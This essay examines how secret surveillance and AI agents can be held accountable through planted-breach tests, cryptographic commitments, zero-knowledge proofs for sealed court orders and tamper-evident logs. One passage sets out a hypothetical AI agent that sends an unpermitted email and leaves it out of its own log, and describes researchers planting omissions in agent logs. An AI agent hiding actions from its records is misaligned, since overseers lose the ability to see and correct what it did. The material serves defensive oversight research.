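If a separate team hides 50 known breaches among the records and reviewers find 45, the overseer's detection rate is about 90%. With only 50 breaches, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 78% to 97%. Finding 450 out of 500 would narrow it to between 87% and 92%.

The published detection rate of 90% holds only if the planted cases resemble real breaches. Suppose half of real breaches are careless mistakes, which reviewers find as often as the planted cases, and officials deliberately conceal the other half, so reviewers find only 20% of those. The true detection rate is then 55%. If these rates applied to whole programmes, with false alarms on 2% of proper ones, a clean report would raise confidence that a programme is proper from 70% to 84%. Readers who believed the published rate would be 96% confident.

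The team can make its cases more realistic by copying past misuse, such as a search with a false reason or one under a colleague's account. Critics of the agency could get clearances and write some of the cases, since they wouldn't want to make the test easy. The reviewers must not know which records are false, and the team has to remove those records afterwards so that nobody acts on them. Testers could examine the commissioners who approve warrants in the same way, by mixing a few defective applications with the real ones. A low refusal rate would then be more informative, because the public would know how many of the defective applications the commissioners had approved.

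Citizens would see the score and a general description of the cases. They would have to trust the team not to choose easy cases or leak the answers. The score also wouldn't cover kinds of misuse that the team didn't think of.

### Sealed records

Cryptography can reduce the number of people the public has to trust. The simplest tool is a commitment, which keeps a record secret and prevents anyone from changing it later. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares a commitment to a locked box with a message inside. Whoever has the key can open the box in front of others to show them the original message.

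In practice, the box is a short string of characters. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same one. To commit to a message *m*, an official adds a long random number *r* and publishes

*c* = hash(*m*, *r*).

To open the commitment, the official reveals *m* and *r*, so anyone can recompute *c*. If the commitment didn't include the random number *r*, someone could hash a list of email addresses and see whether any matched *c*.

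An overseer could already use this tool by publishing a commitment to the full text of a classified report on the day it finishes the report. If the government declassified the report ten years later, readers could confirm that nobody had changed it since. In the worked example on withheld findings, clean reports lost much of their value because officials could hide adverse findings unnoticed. A commitment wouldn't prevent this, but the threat of later exposure might deter officials from hiding findings.

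### Proofs about secret court orders

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a record is true without revealing the record. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of such proofs for American court orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. Courts often seal these orders so that suspects don't find out, and according to Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, the courts frequently forget to unseal them. The secrecy also makes abuse harder to notice. In a 2016 case, a Brooklyn prosecutor allegedly forged judges' signatures to spy on a love interest for about a year.

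In the proposed system, judges, police and companies all post to a public list that nobody can edit:

1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police post a commitment to the request they send to the company, with a proof that it matches a judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that the data are what the order covers.

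For example, the police can prove that the email address in their request is the one the judge approved. If the two commitments are *c*₁ and *c*₂, they prove that they know messages and random numbers such that

*c*₁ = hash(*m*₁, *r*₁), *c*₂ = hash(*m*₂, *r*₂) and *m*₁ = *m*₂.

Anyone can check the proof without learning the address. If a link to one order would reveal too much, the police can instead prove that the address matches one of the last 1,000 orders. The Brooklyn prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge had posted a matching order.

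Courts could also publish national totals without telling each other their own figures. In a simplified version with three appeals courts, a judge who issued seven orders splits that number at random into three parts, such as 40, −55 and 22, and sends one to each court. Each court adds up the parts it receives from all the judges, and the three sums add up to the national total. The real design uses twelve courts, and the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve is honest.

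Frankle and colleagues built the main components and tested them on a computer with 16 processor cores.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two sealed records match | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that a sealed record matches one of 1,000 others | About a third of a second |
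| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges, once the courts have the parts | Less than 20 seconds |
| Counting how many judges issued more than a given number of orders | Tens of minutes in the largest tests |

These times are short compared with the hours or days that the paperwork for a surveillance order often takes. The researchers simulated the judges with random figures, so the tests show that the mathematics is fast enough but don't show whether hundreds of courts would use it correctly. Smith called the system a "proof of concept" that he hoped court administrators would take up, according to MIT CSAIL (2018), the researchers' computer science laboratory.

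The public still has to trust judges to post their orders honestly. It also has to trust whoever sets up the proof system to destroy the secret numbers used to create it, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions set up the system together, which is safe if at least one of them does its part properly.

Proofs also can't show that an order was justified. If the police lied to the judge, their request would still match the order. A computer can compare two email addresses, but it can't easily prove that a suspicion was reasonable. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, an earlier paper by Goldwasser and Park, proposes using such proofs where the law itself is secret, and it has the same limit. Citizens could learn that officials followed the law, but without reading it, they couldn't tell whether they would have accepted it.

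### Logs of what AI systems do

Researchers have since applied similar tools to AI agents. A common design is a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Other structures let an agency prove that an entry belongs to a log without revealing the rest. *Right to History* (2026) applies these structures to AI agents and reports that such a proof takes only about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. Similar logs already protect the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites.

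An agency that controls the whole log can change an entry and then recalculate the rest of the hash chain. To rule this out, the agency must regularly give the latest hash to somebody outside its control. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about Amazon's cloud logs, whose integrity checks are no help in a dispute with Amazon because they rely on trusting Amazon.

Proving that a particular AI model produced a particular answer is much harder than comparing two sealed records. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none offers zero-knowledge proofs of its models' outputs. Creating such proofs for the largest models would take far too much time and computing power to be commercially viable. Anthropic and Google sign some records of their models' reasoning or use of other software, but outsiders can't use these signatures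 to verify where a record came from.

Proving only a sample of answers saves effort. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an AI company commits in advance to the model it claims to run and to technical records of each answer. An auditor sends questions that look like an ordinary user's, waits for the answers, then reveals who it is and demands a proof. The company can't give auditors special treatment because it doesn't know who they are when it answers. This catches a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but not an official who uses the right model for the wrong purpose.

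Overseers often don't need proofs about the model. An agency can show that an analyst's query belonged to an approved case just by proving that two sealed case numbers match, a kind of proof that was already fast in 2018. The bigger difficulty is that the agency runs the system. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI and judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the AI itself. Cryptography may therefore work best when a government wants to prove its honesty, or when a court or legislature can force it to accept independent equipment.

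### Uses that nobody logged

No proof about logged uses can rule out misuse that was never logged. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. In one, an AI agent sends two emails, both with permission, and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without permission and leaves it out of the log. The logs are identical, so a reviewer who sees only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. Signatures and hash chains can't reveal the missing email because they protect only the entries that exist.

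FBI agents, for example, used a filter that ran searches without recording them in the bureau's search log. If the bureau had sealed every entry in that log, all the entries would have passed inspection while the unrecorded searches continued.

An agency can design a system to refuse any action until it has saved a record, as *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes for AI agents. A fault in the log can then stop urgent work. The design also covers only actions that go through the checkpoint, so an official who finds another route leaves no record. Proving something about every use of a model raises a similar problem. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors would probably need extensive access and tight security just to know that they had found all the uses.

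The best remedy is a second record that the agency doesn't write. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log shows three emails, but the mail server that delivered them shows four. Zhao also reports an experiment in which other researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log kept by an agent's own software. The software's hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. An overseer could run this kind of planted-case test, although catching all 28 is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 90%.

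For a government system, the second record could be a count of requests kept by whoever runs the servers. If the servers handled 10 million requests and the agency logged 9.8 million, someone would have to explain the other 200,000. An overseer could publish that gap without revealing a single request. Officials could still defeat the comparison by colluding with the people who run the servers, or by using a system the overseer doesn't know about. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their design. Police and companies can expose each other's false entries, but if they conspire, the public list may show nothing wrong.

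Zhao's proposed verdicts would also make overseers' reports clearer. One proven breach contradicts a claim that every use followed the rules. The claim is supported only if the records cover every use and show that each one complied. If the records neither contradict nor support the claim, the reviewer should call it undecidable and name the missing record. When an overseer says only that it "found no serious misuse", readers may not be able to tell whether the claim is supported or undecidable.

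### Proofs that few people can follow

Most citizens will never check a zero-knowledge proof, so such proofs could leave them dependent on experts. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that openness about algorithms can do the same, even though it promises to empower people.

Citizens already depend on experts to read classified files, and they can't choose those experts. But anyone with a computer and the right training, including the agency's fiercest critics, can check a published proof without a security clearance. As with overseers' reports, citizens who don't understand the mathematics can expect those critics to speak up if a proof is invalid.

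A more serious danger is that people will think a proof covers more than it does. "Cryptographically verified" sounds impressive even if an agency has proved only that nobody edited an incomplete log. Agencies should publish a plain sentence beside each proof, such as "This shows that every logged search had an approved case number, but not that every search was logged or that the approvals were sound." Researchers could test whether readers understand the distinction before an agency uses the proofs to reassure the public.

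### Can accountability distort experts' work?

Nguyen's main objection would apply even if everybody understood the evidence. Experts often act for reasons that outsiders can't assess, such as a doctor's trained sense that a baby is ill. If experts have to justify themselves to the public, they come under pressure to use reasons the public can follow, and their work may suffer. Nguyen distinguishes three effects:

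- **Deception:** experts act as before but invent acceptable reasons.
- **Limitation:** they avoid actions they can't justify publicly.
- **Guidance:** they start to pursue whatever the public can measure.

One of Nguyen's examples is a US government report that rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have had fewer convictions and so might have looked worse.

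All three effects could occur in an intelligence agency. An analyst might choose an innocent-sounding reason from a menu, as a Santa Cruz councillor feared police officers would do with Flock's cameras. Another might skip a useful search because a mistake would count against her, as some officials feared would happen at the FBI. Managers might favour easy cases to improve the compliance rate.

Nguyen accepts that close surveillance of powerful institutions can be right when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. The stakes are high in secret government surveillance and the selection of military targets, and secrecy makes corruption harder to rule out. Nguyen also mainly criticizes making experts answer to the general public. Cleared reviewers who know the work can consider an analyst's real reasons, so they are less likely to distort the work, but the public then has to trust the reviewers.

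Zero-knowledge proofs avoid part of the problem because the analyst doesn't have to explain anything to the public. But they work only for rules that a computer can check. An agency can easily prove that every search had an approved case number, but not that every search was reasonable. An agency that wanted an impressive record might therefore replace a rule requiring reasonable searches with one requiring case numbers. It would be better to keep both rules, prove compliance with the case-number rule and leave reasonableness to human reviewers.

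Planted cases could then show whether those reviewers are competent. Nguyen uses the term "litmus test" for a result that outsiders can recognise as a sign of expertise, such as a bridge that stays up. Finding 45 of 50 planted breaches is such a result, and it doesn't require reviewers to explain their methods. Nguyen also warns that outsiders often choose bad litmus tests. If reviewers' budgets depended on the score, they might become very good at finding planted breaches and neglect everything else, so the team planting them would have to keep changing what it hides.
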